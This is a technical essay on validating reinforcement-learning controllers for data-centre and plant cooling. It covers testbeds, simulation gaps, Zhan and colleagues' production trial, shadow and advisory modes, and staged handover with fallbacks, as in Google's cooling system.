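Physical testbeds are useful for finding out what happens to real equipment under conditions that an operator would not risk. Cooling servers with outside air saves energy, but data centres in the tropics had avoided it because the air is hot and humid all year. To find out whether it could work there, Le, Wang and colleagues built two identical server rooms on a data-centre operator's site (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control*, 2020).

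Each room had four racks with six servers, plus six devices that imitated the heat and airflow of more servers. These could give off up to 30 kW, about as much as 100 servers. Fans, a cooling coil and a heater let the researchers control the supply air, and adjustable dampers let them mix hot exhaust air back into it. They fitted 85 sensors in each room.

The researchers raised the supply air as high as 37 °C, the local record, and measured the speed of processors, disks and memory. In 1,235 hours of tests, they found no loss of performance as long as enough air flowed. A customer would have been very unlikely to agree to this experiment, and the weather would rarely have provided the conditions. On a testbed, researchers can repeat the same heat load as often as they like, stop a fan at a chosen moment, and let a controller fail until the room reaches its limit. With two identical rooms,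 they could run an old and a new controller side by side in the same weather.

However, Le and colleagues tested their learned controllers only in simulation, not in these rooms. They used the measurements to build a model, trained the controllers in it and compared them in a simulation driven by recorded outdoor weather. The controllers chose the airflow, the amount of cooling and the share of hot exhaust air to mix in. Mixing in hot air lowers the relative humidity, which matters because above about 65 per cent, moisture can combine with pollutants and corrode the servers. In a simulated run of 5,000 minutes, the learned controllers used less cooling power than a simple rule that adjusted the settings step by step.

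The model's typical error was 0.76 °C for temperature and 6.9 percentage points for humidity. A controller that keeps the modelled humidity just under 65 per cent could therefore easily leave the real humidity at 70 per cent. A neural network fitted to the testbed data was slightly more accurate, with errors of 0.57 °C and 5.4 percentage points. The researchers preferred the physics-based model for training because a controller would explore conditions missing from the data.

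An earlier version of the study also included model predictive control, which found the best settings in simulation but took an average of 573 seconds to choose an action that was due every 60 seconds. Any real-time test would reveal this kind of fault, but a simulator that pauses until the controller responds can hide it. Faster computers have since reduced the problem.

### Why a small room can mislead

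A testbed has real fans and real air, but a larger room may still respond differently. The basic heat balance shows why:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - Q$$

Here *C* is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the air and equipment by one degree. *P* is the heat from the servers and *Q* the heat that the cooling removes. If all cooling stops, *Q* is zero, and the time to reach the temperature limit is

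$$t = \frac{C \times \text{temperature margin}}{P}$$

The table applies this to two imaginary rooms. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Small test room | Large live room |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from servers, *P* | 10 kW | 1,000 kW |
| Heat capacity, *C* | 1,000 kJ/°C | 20,000 kJ/°C |
| Margin below the limit | 5 °C | 5 °C |
| Equal cooling units | 2 | 10 |
| Time to the limit if all cooling stops | 500 s | 100 s |
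| Warming in 5 minutes if cooling is 10% too low | 0.3 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Time to the limit if one unit stops | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |

The large room produces 100 times as much heat but has only 20 times the heat capacity, because its servers stand closer together. If all cooling stops, the large room reaches the temperature limit in a fifth of the time. A controller that acts every five minutes could respond at least once in the small room before the limit is reached, but in the large room the temperature could pass the limit before the controller next acts.

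The difference also matters in normal operation. Cutting the cooling by a tenth has five times the effect in the large room, so a policy tuned in the small one would tend to make adjustments that are too large. Yet the two rooms warm equally fast when a single unit stops, if the others keep running as before. A testbed can therefore match a facility well for one fault and badly for another. Developers with a fair estimate of *C* can do this calculation before they build anything.

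The formula treats the air as evenly mixed. In a real room, the racks next to a failed unit heat up first, so some servers reach the limit before the average temperature does. Cooling units also affect each other, since each may respond to cold air that another has supplied. Two units form only one pair and ten form 45, so a policy can learn to coordinate two fans without learning anything useful about coordinating ten.

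Testbeds also differ from working facilities in ways that have little to do with size. A testbed fan may change speed smoothly, while the facility's fans have three fixed speeds. A testbed with new, closely spaced sensors won't show the trouble that one drifting thermometer can cause. Researchers also tend to leave a controller alone during a test, but an operator who distrusts it may change a setpoint halfway through.

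### Comparing the same controller in simulation and in use

The direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same controller in both, under similar conditions and against the same baseline. There are still few trials in real buildings. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a handful, including one that lasted 22 days. Even when researchers test a controller in both settings, the results may not be comparable.

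In a study reviewed by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, Silvestri and colleagues trained a controller in a simplified model of a real building. In simulation, it controlled temperature as well as an ideal model predictive control program but used 29 per cent more energy. During a two-month cooling season in the building, it controlled temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The two tests used different baselines, so their results don't show how much the controller's performance changed between simulation and the building.

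Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, tested a controller in a simulated twin of an occupied house in Madrid and then in the house itself. The controller set the temperature of the heating water and the valves for each zone every 30 minutes. Over a simulated winter, one bedroom fell as much as 2 °C below its comfort range. In the real trial, from 24 March to 5 April 2026, sunshine heated some rooms to the top of the range or beyond while their valves were closed, though by less than 1 °C according to the researchers. The real trial missed the coldest months, so the difference in results could come from errors in the twin, the season or both.

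The trial did show in detail what the twin had left out:

- Two measurements that the controller used in simulation were not available in the house.
- Outdoor humidity and sunshine differed from the weather file used for training.
- Showers released bursts of moisture, which spread to other rooms when people left the bathroom door open.
- The metal box around the valve relays could block their Wi-Fi signal, and a missed command could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next decision.
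- Occupants changed their thermostats repeatedly when the slow floor heating did not respond at once.

The physical valves also took one or two minutes to move. This delay hardly mattered because the controller made decisions half an hour apart, but it would have been a serious problem for a controller that acted every minute.

Manjavacas and colleagues stress that the policy ran in the house without fine-tuning, but they had already retrained it without the missing measurements and changed the twin to match the humidity they found. The successful transfer therefore depended on access to the real building. They had also tested an earlier controller in simulated houses with worse insulation, windows and draughts. Its average comfort violation stayed near 0.1 °C in most cases and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst. Those tests were sensible but did not include missing sensors, blocked Wi-Fi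 or showers.

An experiment with video games shows how much sensing and actuation alone can matter. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) trained a program in a game simulator, then had it watch a real screen through a camera and play through an electronic keyboard. Its performance fell by 1,160 per cent of the human level. The game's rules had not changed, so the loss came from the camera, the keyboard and their delays. A program trained directly on the physical setup reached about 49 per cent of the human level after ten million steps. The size of the drop does not apply to a cooling plant, which changes far more slowly than a video game.

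### Meta's cooling controller

Meta's pilot is good evidence that simulator training can work in a live data centre. Meta explained in 2024 that its program controls the supply airflow setpoint, which determines how hard the fans work. The company trained the program in a physics-based simulator that included the building's shape, materials and cooling equipment, starting each run from a state recorded in a real data centre. The program tried different airflows and learned from the actions with the best results. Engineers could also simulate weather and loads that the data centre had not yet experienced.

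Meta began the pilot in one data-centre region in 2021. Over about two years, the pilot reduced fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. The company reports that temperatures never left their permitted range. The data centres are designed for a fairly wide range of supply air temperatures, from 18 to 30 °C.

The program's limited role probably helped. It chose only one setpoint, and the building management system kept its separate loops for temperature and humidity. Fan power varies with roughly the cube of airflow, so a steady cut of about 7 per cent in airflow is enough to save 20 per cent of fan energy. The policy may therefore have stayed close to conditions in which the plant had already run. Meta's account omits the saving that its simulator predicted, so it shows that the method worked there but not how accurate the simulator was.

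### What a pass justifies

Testbeds and simulators are good at ruling out bad designs. If a policy overheats a simulated room under ordinary loads, there is little reason to try it in a real one. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the policy may have a fault that the testbed or simulator cannot reveal.

Suppose developers have 100 candidate policies. Thirty have faults that appear on the testbed, ten have faults that appear only in the live facility, and sixty are sound. A perfect test on this testbed rejects the first thirty, leaving seventy policies, of which ten are faulty. The faulty share falls from 40% to about 14%, but repeating the same tests will not reduce it further. Likewise, thousands of simulated runs can establish a low failure rate only for the simulated plant.

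Choosing the policy that scores highest in a simulator can magnify the effect of the simulator's errors, much as Q-learning selects actions whose values it overestimates. The more policies developers compare, the more likely they are to find one that exploits an error in the simulator. They can reduce this risk by testing the finalists in a separately built model or on physical equipment.

Developers also need to investigate a failed test before discarding the design. The cause may be a delay in the test rig or a temperature swing that exists only in the digital twin. If the live facility has the same weakness, the developers have found a fault at little expense. If it doesn't, they need to fix the rig or twin and repeat the test.

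## How did one study divide its work between a production data centre and a testbed?

Zhan and colleagues tested their learned controller in a commercial data centre and in a small test room with 22 servers. In the data centre, they measured how much energy it saved in rooms full of working servers and whether the air stayed below 25 °C. They used the test room to try rival controllers and versions of their own with parts removed, which they could not do in the data centre because its operator tolerated no safety violations.

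The two production rooms handled computing for a large Chinese video-sharing website. Room A has 11 cooling units and an average server load of about 550 kW, and Room B has 10 units and an average load of about 610 kW. Global Data Solutions employed four of the authors, helped to fund the study and supported the production experiments.

### From operating records to a policy

The researchers used no simulator at any stage. They exported about 20 months of records from Room A and 15 months from Room B, sampled every five minutes. These came to roughly 180,000 and 140,000 samples, each with more than 100 measurements and settings. That is a small dataset for offline reinforcement learning, where benchmarks often supply a million samples for much simpler tasks. The records also covered only a small part of the range of possible fan speeds and valve openings, because the PID loops had run the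 cooling units as a group and operators seldom changed the temperature setpoints.

The researchers began training by modelling the room with a graph neural network, which passes information only along a fixed map of connections. Each sensor and cooling unit is a point on the map. Links connect each sensor to neighbouring sensors, whose readings tend to move together, and to nearby cooling units. The network therefore doesn't have to learn from scarce data that a cooling unit at one end of the room hardly affects a sensor at the other. Server power and incoming water temperature are separate inputs because the cooling units cannot change them.

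The model compresses the readings into a state description *z*ₛ and the settings into an action description *z*ₐ. A forward network *f* then predicts how the state will change over the next step, and a reverse network *g* starts from the next state and predicts the change back. In training, the researchers penalised any disagreement between the two:

$$\ell_{\text{T-sym}} = \left\| f(z_s, z_a) + g\big(z_s + f(z_s, z_a),\, z_a\big) \right\|^2$$

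Suppose the state were a single temperature. The air is at 24.0 °C, and *f* predicts that the current settings will change it by −0.3 °C. Given 23.7 °C and the same settings, *g* should return +0.3. If it returns +0.1, the two predictions add up to −0.2 and the penalty is 0.04.

This term comes from Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beneath the Surface*. They named it after time-reversal symmetry, which means that a physical law holds equally well with time running backwards, as many do. A cooled room lacks this symmetry, since heat does not flow back from the cold water into the air by itself. Cheng and colleagues allow for irreversible actions and friction by giving the reverse network the current action instead of the next one. In this form, the term requires little more than for the two networks' predictions about the same step to be consistent. Any room can satisfy it if, under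 the same settings, different starting states lead to different states five minutes later. The term therefore adds less physics than its name suggests, but it makes the model harder to overfit. On simulated robots, the method still performed well with as little as 1 per cent of the usual data.

A large difference between the two networks' outputs is also a sign that an action may lie outside what the model has learned. A small difference is less informative, because both networks learned from the same narrow records and can make the same mistake.

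The second stage trained the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\, Q\big(\phi(s,\pi(s))\big) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 - \ell_{\text{T-sym}}\big(\phi(s,\pi(s))\big)\right]$$

where φ is the compression step and *a* is the recorded action. The first term favours actions with a high estimated value. The second is the penalty mentioned earlier for departing from recorded actions. The third penalises actions on which the forward and reverse networks disagree. The weight λ is a constant α divided by the average size of *Q*, and α was the only setting that the researchers tuned. They tried values from 2.5 to 10 and found that raising it saved more energy, up to a point.

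Besides the two terms described earlier, for fan power and for warm air in the cold aisles, the reward has two that penalise wide valve openings and warm air leaving the cooling units. The researchers set the weight of each term to one divided by its average in the records, so that all four had a similar scale. This is convenient, but it makes the weight on overheating depend on how warm the room used to be rather than on the damage that heat could do.

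They used tests on stored data and open-loop inspections to pick the best policies, then connected those policies to the equipment. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) add a step in which they run candidate policies in a digital twin of the cooling system and experts check the results before a policy takes control. They report energy savings of up to 4.09 per cent over conventional control.

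### Averaging over five steps

The program sends the cooling units the average of the policy's latest output and the four before it. If the policy's output has been a steady fan speed of 60 per cent, then rises to 80 and stays there, the fan receives 64, 68, 72, 76 and then 80 per cent.

Averaging protects the equipment from abrupt changes in commands and reduces the effect of a single bad output to a fifth. It also slows the response, so with five-minute steps the full change arrives 20 minutes after the first partial one. In the hypothetical large room described earlier, the air reached its temperature limit about 17 minutes after one of ten units stopped. The full response would have come too late, although the partial steps would have slowed the warming.

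### The trial in two server rooms

The operator at first let the researchers control only four cooling units in each room, while PID loops ran the rest. After those runs went well, the researchers controlled six units and then all of them. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Controller | When it ran (2024) | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
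| PID | 5 and 6 May, 6.5 and 7.5 daytime hours | 4.42, 4.32 | 6.03, 6.04 |
| Learned, 4 units | 7, 8 and 9 May, 6.5 to 7.5 daytime hours each | 3.62, 3.68, 3.63 | 5.16, 5.18, 5.19 |
| Learned, 6 units | 23 to 29 September, 143.5 hours | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| Learned, all units | Room A: 11 to 12 November, 24 hours; Room B: 30 October to 1 November, 55 hours | 3.40 | 4.85 |

These figures are 14 to 21 per cent lower than under PID control. The policy generally ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider. It was in use for over 2,000 hours (about 83 days) between January and December 2024. Zhan and colleagues observed no breach of the 25 °C limit, and the cold aisles stayed well below it. The hours combine runs with different numbers of units and probably more than one version of the policy, and they are too few to give more than a loose upper bound on how often breaches would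 occur.

Most of the saving came when the first four units switched to the learned policy. Room B's ten cooling units drew about 37 kW in total under PID control, 31 kW with four units under the learned policy, and 30 kW with all ten. If all ten had drawn equal power before and the other six did not change, the power drawn by those four must have fallen by more than a third. Fan power varies with the cube of fan speed, so this would take a drop of about 14 per cent in speed.

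The longest comparison took place in Room B with four units. The learned policy ran from 17 June to 1 July and the PID controllers from 2 to 16 July. The researchers plotted each hour's energy ratio against that hour's server load. The policy's ratio was lower at every load, and the gap widened as the load rose. Under PID control, the ratio hardly changed with load. Both controllers kept the cold aisles below 25 °C. Hot-aisle temperatures clustered around 29 and 31.5 °C under PID control and stayed closer to 30 °C under the policy.

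### How well the comparisons match

The baseline in the table comes from 14 daytime hours on two days in May. The runs with all units were in autumn and included nights. Weather can change the temperature of the water from the cooling plant, and colder water lets a unit remove the same heat with less air. Some of the 20 and 21 per cent savings could therefore come from the season. Later runs also controlled more units, so the table does not separate the effect of controlling more units from the effect of the time of year.

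The May runs make a better comparison because the two controllers ran within five days of each other, for similar hours and under similar loads. The policy's ratio was 14 to 18 per cent lower. For the autumn runs, the researchers plotted the ratio just before and just after the policy took over all the units, on 10–11 November in Room A and 29–30 October in Room B, and it fell clearly in both rooms. The saving with all units therefore looks real, but its size is less certain than that of the saving with four units.

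The two 14-day periods were consecutive, so any difference in weather between late June and early July would favour one controller. Matching hours by server load does not correct for this. Switching controllers every day or two would have spread the weather more evenly between the two controllers.

Zhan and colleagues also compared two 48-hour periods in Room B, but this comparison adds less evidence than it seems to. The learned policy's period, 29 June to 1 July, was the end of its 14-day run. The PID period, 13 to 15 May, included a short burst of drastic changes in fan speed and valve opening that did not occur under the policy. Videos on the project page show the room's temperature field over 24 hours under each controller, on 14 May for PID and 30 June for the policy. Both days fall within the 48-hour periods, so the more even temperatures in the videos do not come from another independent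 trial.

One test avoided the problem of different dates by running both controllers at the same time in Room B, with a PID loop on one cooling unit and the policy on another. When the load on one rack dropped sharply and then rose again, the policy adjusted promptly, while the PID loop left its fan speed unchanged and barely moved its valve. Both units had the same weather and water supply, but this was a single event, and each unit also responded to air that the other had cooled.

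### Fan power and the rest of the cooling plant

The percentages apply only to the cooling units in the server rooms, not to the chillers, cooling towers and pumps that supply the cold water. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the result as energy savings in the data centre's cooling system, and later work repeats the figure without the qualification. Jadhav and Liu, for example, cite it as energy savings of 14–21 per cent in a production data centre.

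By a rough calculation, cutting the consumption of the units in Room B by a fifth would save about 3 per cent of the cooling energy. This assumes that cooling took 30 per cent of the building's energy, the low end of the range that Zhan and colleagues give for a typical data centre, and that the servers took the other 70. Cooling would then equal about 43 per cent of server energy. The units in Room B used 6 per cent of server energy, or about a seventh of the cooling total. The percentage saved would be larger in a building with a more efficient cooling plant.

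The policy could also have shifted energy use from the fans to the pumps. It opened the valves wider to make up for slower fans, and wider valves can increase the flow of water, which makes the pumps work harder. A wider valve does not by itself give the chillers more heat to remove, because the water has to carry away the heat of the servers and fans under either controller.

The researchers checked for this during the two autumn takeovers. The frequency of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the water entering the units both stayed stable while the units' energy use fell. This makes a large shift unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. Pump power rises roughly with the cube of pump speed, so a 1 per cent increase in speed would be hard to see on a graph but would use about 3 per cent more power. If the same pumps also served other rooms, the effect of one room would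 be even harder to see. Metering the pumps and chillers would have been a more direct check.

### Seven controllers in the test room

A bad controller could do little harm in the test room. The servers there ran artificial tasks, and software held their load at a chosen level. In the data centre, the website's users determined the load.

They compared seven controllers at three server loads, 4.9, 7.4 and 8.0 kW. Each controller ran for six hours at each load, 126 hours in all. The two conventional ones were the cooling unit's own PID controller and the model predictive method from Google's 2018 trial. The other five learned their policies from the test room's records:

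- the method that Zhan's team had developed for the data centre
- CCA, a method for data-centre cooling that normally learns by trying actions in a simulator
- conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the records
- implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of such actions at all
- FISOR, which works out from the records where the controller can still keep within its limits, and seeks reward only there

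The researchers set the cold-aisle limit at 22 °C to make the task harder. CCA and CQL saved energy but exceeded the limit. Zhan and colleagues report that their method had the highest energy efficiency at all three loads, with no violations.

The result for CCA is limited evidence of how the method performs as its developers designed it. CCA normally learns by trying actions, but there was no reliable simulator, so the researchers trained it on stored records, which exposed it to the extrapolation error described earlier. The result for CQL is more informative because its developers built it to learn from stored records. CQL estimates the value of untried actions conservatively, but it can still let a room get too warm.

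These two controllers show why the comparison could not take place in the data centre. Nobody could be sure before the test which methods would break the limit, and testing them in Room B would have required the operator to let several unproven controllers cool the website's servers. At least two of them might have overheated the air. In the test room, a cold aisle slightly above 22 °C was still within the limit used in the data centre.

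The researchers used the same room to test weaker versions of their method. Without the time-reversal term, the policy saved less energy at both low and high load. They tested the graph network instead by measuring how well the model predicted future states of Room B. Its errors were smaller with the graph than without it, especially several steps ahead. But that comparison used recorded data, and as the fan example showed, a model can predict such data well while misjudging the effect of the controls. The test room has only one cooling unit, so tests there could not show whether the graph helps a policy coordinate ten units.

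They also multiplied the weight on cold-aisle temperature by five and by ten, training a new policy each time. None of the policies broke the limit. At low load, the energy ratios were 29.7 per cent with the original weight, 29.4 with five times the weight and 31.0 with ten times. At high load, they were 26.9, 27.5 and 26.1. A heavier penalty on warm air should increase energy use, but at high load the heaviest penalty gave the lowest ratio. Differences of 3 or 4 per cent between six-hour runs may therefore be due to chance, as may small gaps between the seven controllers.

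### Differences between the test room and the data centre

| | Data centre | Test room |
|---|---|---|
| Server load | about 550 and 610 kW | 5 to 8 kW |
| Cooling units | 11 and 10, supplied with cold water | 1, with its own compressor |
| What the policy sets | fan speed and valve opening of each unit | one temperature setpoint |
| Time between decisions | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Cold-aisle limit | 25 °C | 22 °C |
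| Training records | 20 and 15 months, narrow range of settings | 61 days, broader range of settings |

In the test room, a policy chose only the target temperature for the air entering the cooling unit, and the unit's own controller then adjusted the fan and compressor. A method may therefore have kept within the limit partly because the unit's controller was still correcting disturbances. None of the seven controllers tested there had to coordinate several units.

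However, Zhan and colleagues note that the test room's records covered more varied loads and settings, which made the task easier for methods such as CQL. A method that broke the limit after learning from these records would probably not do better after learning from the data centre's narrower ones, though the 22 °C limit was also harder to meet. The comparison is therefore good evidence against putting CQL into Room B without further work, but weaker evidence that the methods that passed would be safe there or would rank in the same order.

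The production trial fills part of this gap for the researchers' own method, because it ran with all ten or eleven units and the narrow records. The study shows that this controller beat the existing PID loops in the data centre. No other learned method ran in those rooms, so the study compares the controller with other learned controllers only in one small room.

### Safety as a penalty

The reward sums a penalty over all cold-aisle sensors, so cooler air in one place can offset a hot spot in another. With a threshold of 25 °C, a sensor that rises from 23 to 27 °C adds 2.0 to the penalty before weighting. Cooling eleven other sensors from 24 to 23 °C removes slightly more than 2.0, so the total penalty would fall even though the air at one sensor would be 2 °C above the threshold.

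No such breach occurred in the data centre or the test room. However, Zhan and colleagues write that penalties in the reward may not be enough to ensure safety "under certain special conditions", and they propose methods with explicit constraints as future work. They do not list the conditions, but a failed cooling unit or a blocked valve would be an obvious candidate, since the ordinary records used to train a policy may contain few or no examples. They also note that they tested in only one data centre and one test room.

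A later version of the method, described by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Sample Efficient Offline RL via T-Symmetry Enforced Latent State-Stitching*, drops the penalty for departing from recorded actions. It first chooses a desirable next state and then works out which action should lead to it. It learned well from small datasets, both on standard benchmarks and in a real industrial test environment. A policy that can depart further from the old controller's behaviour may save more energy, but it needs its own record of safe operation, because the 2,000 hours came from the earlier method.

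Developers can also put the limit outside the policy. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory. Its reward penalises temperature deviations, but if the buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the old rule-based controller also takes over until the temperature is back within limits. This switch works even if the developers chose the wrong weights for the reward.

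## How is control handed over in stages?

In Zhan and colleagues' data centre, the operator first let the learned controller run four cooling units in each room, and only months later let it run all of them. Developers usually hand over control of a live facility in steps like these, so that an early mistake affects little equipment or a person reviews it before it takes effect. The table shows the usual order.

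| Stage | Question it answers | Evidence for moving on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on stored data and in simulation | Does the policy choose sensible actions in known situations? | Actions stay within limits, engineers can explain them, and they promise a benefit | Actions that nobody can explain, or no clear benefit |
| Shadow mode | Does the policy work with live sensors, and on time? | Engineers have reviewed weeks of logged actions, including some from unusual conditions | Missing readings, late outputs, unacceptable actions |
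| Advisory mode | How does the plant respond when operators enter the policy's actions? | Operators accept nearly all recommendations and the process stays in its normal range | Frequent corrections, or corrections that mostly go one way |
| Closed loop on some equipment or for limited hours | Does the process stay stable with nobody in between? | Complete runs without breaches, and a successful test of the switch back | A breach, or repeated takeovers by operators or the fallback controller |
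| Full control | Does it keep working through seasons and maintenance? | No further stage, but monitoring continues | A breach, altered equipment or a new version of the policy |

Facilities set their own thresholds and may skip a stage. Some policies stay in advisory mode permanently.

Going back can mean that the old controller takes over for an hour, or that the team returns the policy to an earlier stage. At the research factory of Lademann and colleagues, the rule-based fallback takes over and returns control automatically. This limits the harm, but it can also keep a poor policy in service. If the fallback stepped in every night, the buffer tank would recover each time and the trial would continue. The team therefore has to count the takeovers and decide in advance how many would require retraining the policy.

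### Two written plans

Naug and colleagues have run their controllers for Frontier's cooling system only in simulation, but they set out four phases for bringing them into use. In the first, operators train policies in the LC-Opt simulator and develop guardrails, rules that stop a policy from breaking temperature or power limits. The second phase connects the policies to a small physical liquid-cooling rig, which tests both the policies and the digital twin. The third runs them in shadow mode in a real data centre. In the fourth, the policy sends commands through the building's control system, at first with limited, supervised control over a non-critical part of the cooling.

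The plan has no advisory stage, and it doesn't specify how long each phase lasts or what result would end it. Naug and colleagues expect shadow mode to let operators "verify performance on real-world data without any risk". This is too hopeful, because performance depends on how the plant responds to the policy's actions, and in shadow mode those actions are never applied.

A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists six steps: tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin, shadow mode, a limited trial with guardrails, and full deployment. Full deployment has to wait until the team has tested its monitoring and its rollback to the old controller. This is sensible because an untested switch may itself disturb the plant, for instance if a PID loop has accumulated error while disconnected.

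### Why shadow mode cannot validate a closed loop

Shadow mode is good for finding faults in the connection between a policy and a plant, because a missing sensor, a temperature in the wrong unit or a late output will appear in the log. Engineers can also see where the policy's outputs differ from the old controller's, but they can't tell from the log whether a difference is an error or an improvement.

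A bigger problem is that the log doesn't show how the policy's small errors would build up over a sequence of actions. The plant always receives the old controller's action, so the old controller produced every state in the log, and the policy's errors don't affect the next reading.

A tank shows how much this can hide. Suppose the tank should stay half full and must not rise above 70 per cent. Every 15 minutes, its level *L* changes according to

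$$L_{t+1} = L_t + 0.5\,(F_t - u_t)$$

where *F* is the inflow and *u* the outflow that the controller sets, both in per cent of the maximum flow. The old controller uses the rule *u* = *F* + 0.4(*L* − 50). It matches the outflow to the inflow and drains a little more when the level is high, which keeps the level within half a point of 50.

A policy trained on these records could easily fail to learn the second part of the rule, because the level hardly changed. Suppose it learned *u* = *F* − 0.4. The outflow would then follow the inflow but be slightly too low, whatever the level.

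At an inflow of 60 and a level of 50, the old controller sets the outflow to 60.0 and the policy would set it to 59.6. Thirty days in shadow mode give 2,880 such comparisons. The two outputs differ by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 0.6. An engineer could easily attribute differences this small to rounding.

In closed loop, the same error raises the level by 0.2 percentage points at each step, so the tank reaches its 70 per cent limit after 100 steps, or 25 hours.

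The bias causes this only when the policy responds too weakly to the level, or not at all. If the policy also reacted to the level, with *u* = *F* − 0.4 + *k*(*L* − 50), the level would settle 0.4/*k* points above its target. With *k* at 0.4, as in the old controller, it would settle at a harmless 51 per cent. With *k* at 0.02, it would rise slowly to the limit, and with *k* at zero it would never settle. The average disagreement in the shadow log would be 0.4 points in all three cases.

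Engineers could find this fault without touching the plant by giving the policy an invented level reading of 60 per cent. A sound policy would raise the outflow by 4 points, but this one would leave it unchanged. A closed-loop run in a simulator would also reveal the drift if the simulator models the level. Both tests take little effort, but someone has to think of checking the right variable.

Shadow mode also poses a problem for policies that use their own previous action as an input, because it can't reproduce the input they would receive in closed loop. Developers can feed such a policy either the action it proposed, which the plant never received, or the action the old controller took, which the policy might never have chosen.

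### What off-policy evaluation adds

Off-policy evaluation uses records from another controller to estimate the results a new policy would produce, such as energy use or time spent near a limit. This differs from a shadow log, which is used to compare actions. Developers can use off-policy evaluation to rank candidate policies and drop the worst before any reaches the plant.

The importance-sampling formula given earlier is one such method. It needs the probability of each logged action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that production systems record these probabilities and use them to correct what they learn. Most plants use deterministic controllers, which don't provide such probabilities.

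Even varied records contain few usable examples of long sequences. Suppose the old controller made a decision every 15 minutes and, independently each time, had a 90 per cent chance of taking the action the new policy would take. A recorded day is useful only if all 96 decisions match, which happens on about one day in 25,000, or once in 68 years. If the two agreed 99 per cent of the time, 38 per cent of days would match, but there would be little reason to install a policy so similar to the old controller.

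Analysts can use shorter episodes instead, since at 90 per cent agreement about two-thirds of recorded hours match on all four decisions. But the tank's level rises by only 0.8 points in an hour, so an estimate based on single hours would miss a drift that takes a day to reach the limit.

Another method trains a network to estimate the new policy's value directly, moving each estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

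This target replaces the best-rated action in the Q-learning target with the new policy's own action. It no longer selects the most overestimated actions, but the network still has to estimate the value of actions that the records don't contain. For the tank, it would also have to estimate what happens at a level of 60 per cent, which the old controller never allowed.

The estimates improve once the policy has run for a while, because the records then include its own actions and their effects. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes deployment as a cycle in which a program runs, researchers analyse its data, and an improved version goes back into use. Records from advisory mode also help, but they need careful interpretation. An operator may reject a recommendation because of a noise from a pump or a call from another unit. If the log omits the reason, the analyst may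 credit the policy with good results that came from the operator's choice of when to follow it.

### Advisory mode and Google's move beyond it

In advisory mode, the plant begins to respond to the policy's actions. An operator who entered every recommended outflow for the tank would see the level reach 54 per cent after five hours and would probably correct it. If the team sees in the log that operators keep correcting in the same direction, it has found the bias. But each correction resets the drift, so the team doesn't learn how far the level would have gone without the operator.

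Some companies stop at this stage. In November 2026, the German chemicals company Evonik described one such system, which its Oxeno business uses at sites in Marl and Antwerp. The developers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models on the results. The models recommend operating points within seconds, and the operators make the final decision. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 per cent.

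Advisory mode also takes up operators' time, which is why Google moved beyond it. In 2016, DeepMind and Google introduced a program that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators learned from it that, for example, spreading the load over more machines could save energy. But Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that entering the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether the program could do it for them.

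By August 2018, a new version was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and chose the best combination that met its safety constraints. Google also added safeguards, since nobody was vetting each action any more. The program discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against constraints the operators had written, and the local control system then checked them again. If the program broke a constraint, control moved automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators could take over at any time, returning the cooling to the site's conventional rules.

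Google also kept the program within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12 to around 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data, so the program was changing while it ran. They describe its operation as safe and dependable but do not say how often it moved to the neutral state or operators took over.

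### Part of the equipment, or part of the day

Running a policy on part of a facility limits the damage it can do, but it can also make the policy look better than it is. Suppose ten equal cooling units together remove 100 kW of heat, and the policy always provides 5 per cent too little cooling. With four units under its control, the shortfall is 2 kW. The six conventional units respond to the warmer air by raising their output about 3 per cent, which makes up the difference. With all ten units under the policy's control, the shortfall is 5 kW and no conventional unit is left to correct it. A team can look for this problem during the partial trial by checking whether the conventional units' output has risen.

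Limited hours can hide slow problems in the same way. In a seven-hour day shift, the biased policy would raise the tank's level to only 55.6 per cent. If operators took over each evening and brought the level back to 50, the policy could pass any number of day shifts and still let the level reach the limit during its first full weekend. At least one run therefore has to be long enough for the slowest drift the engineers can foresee to reach a limit.

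### Two valves on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, and Yokogawa, which supplies industrial control systems, have described each step of handing control to a learned controller at a chemical plant. Almost everything known about the case comes from the two companies. Yokogawa also sponsored the most recent account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

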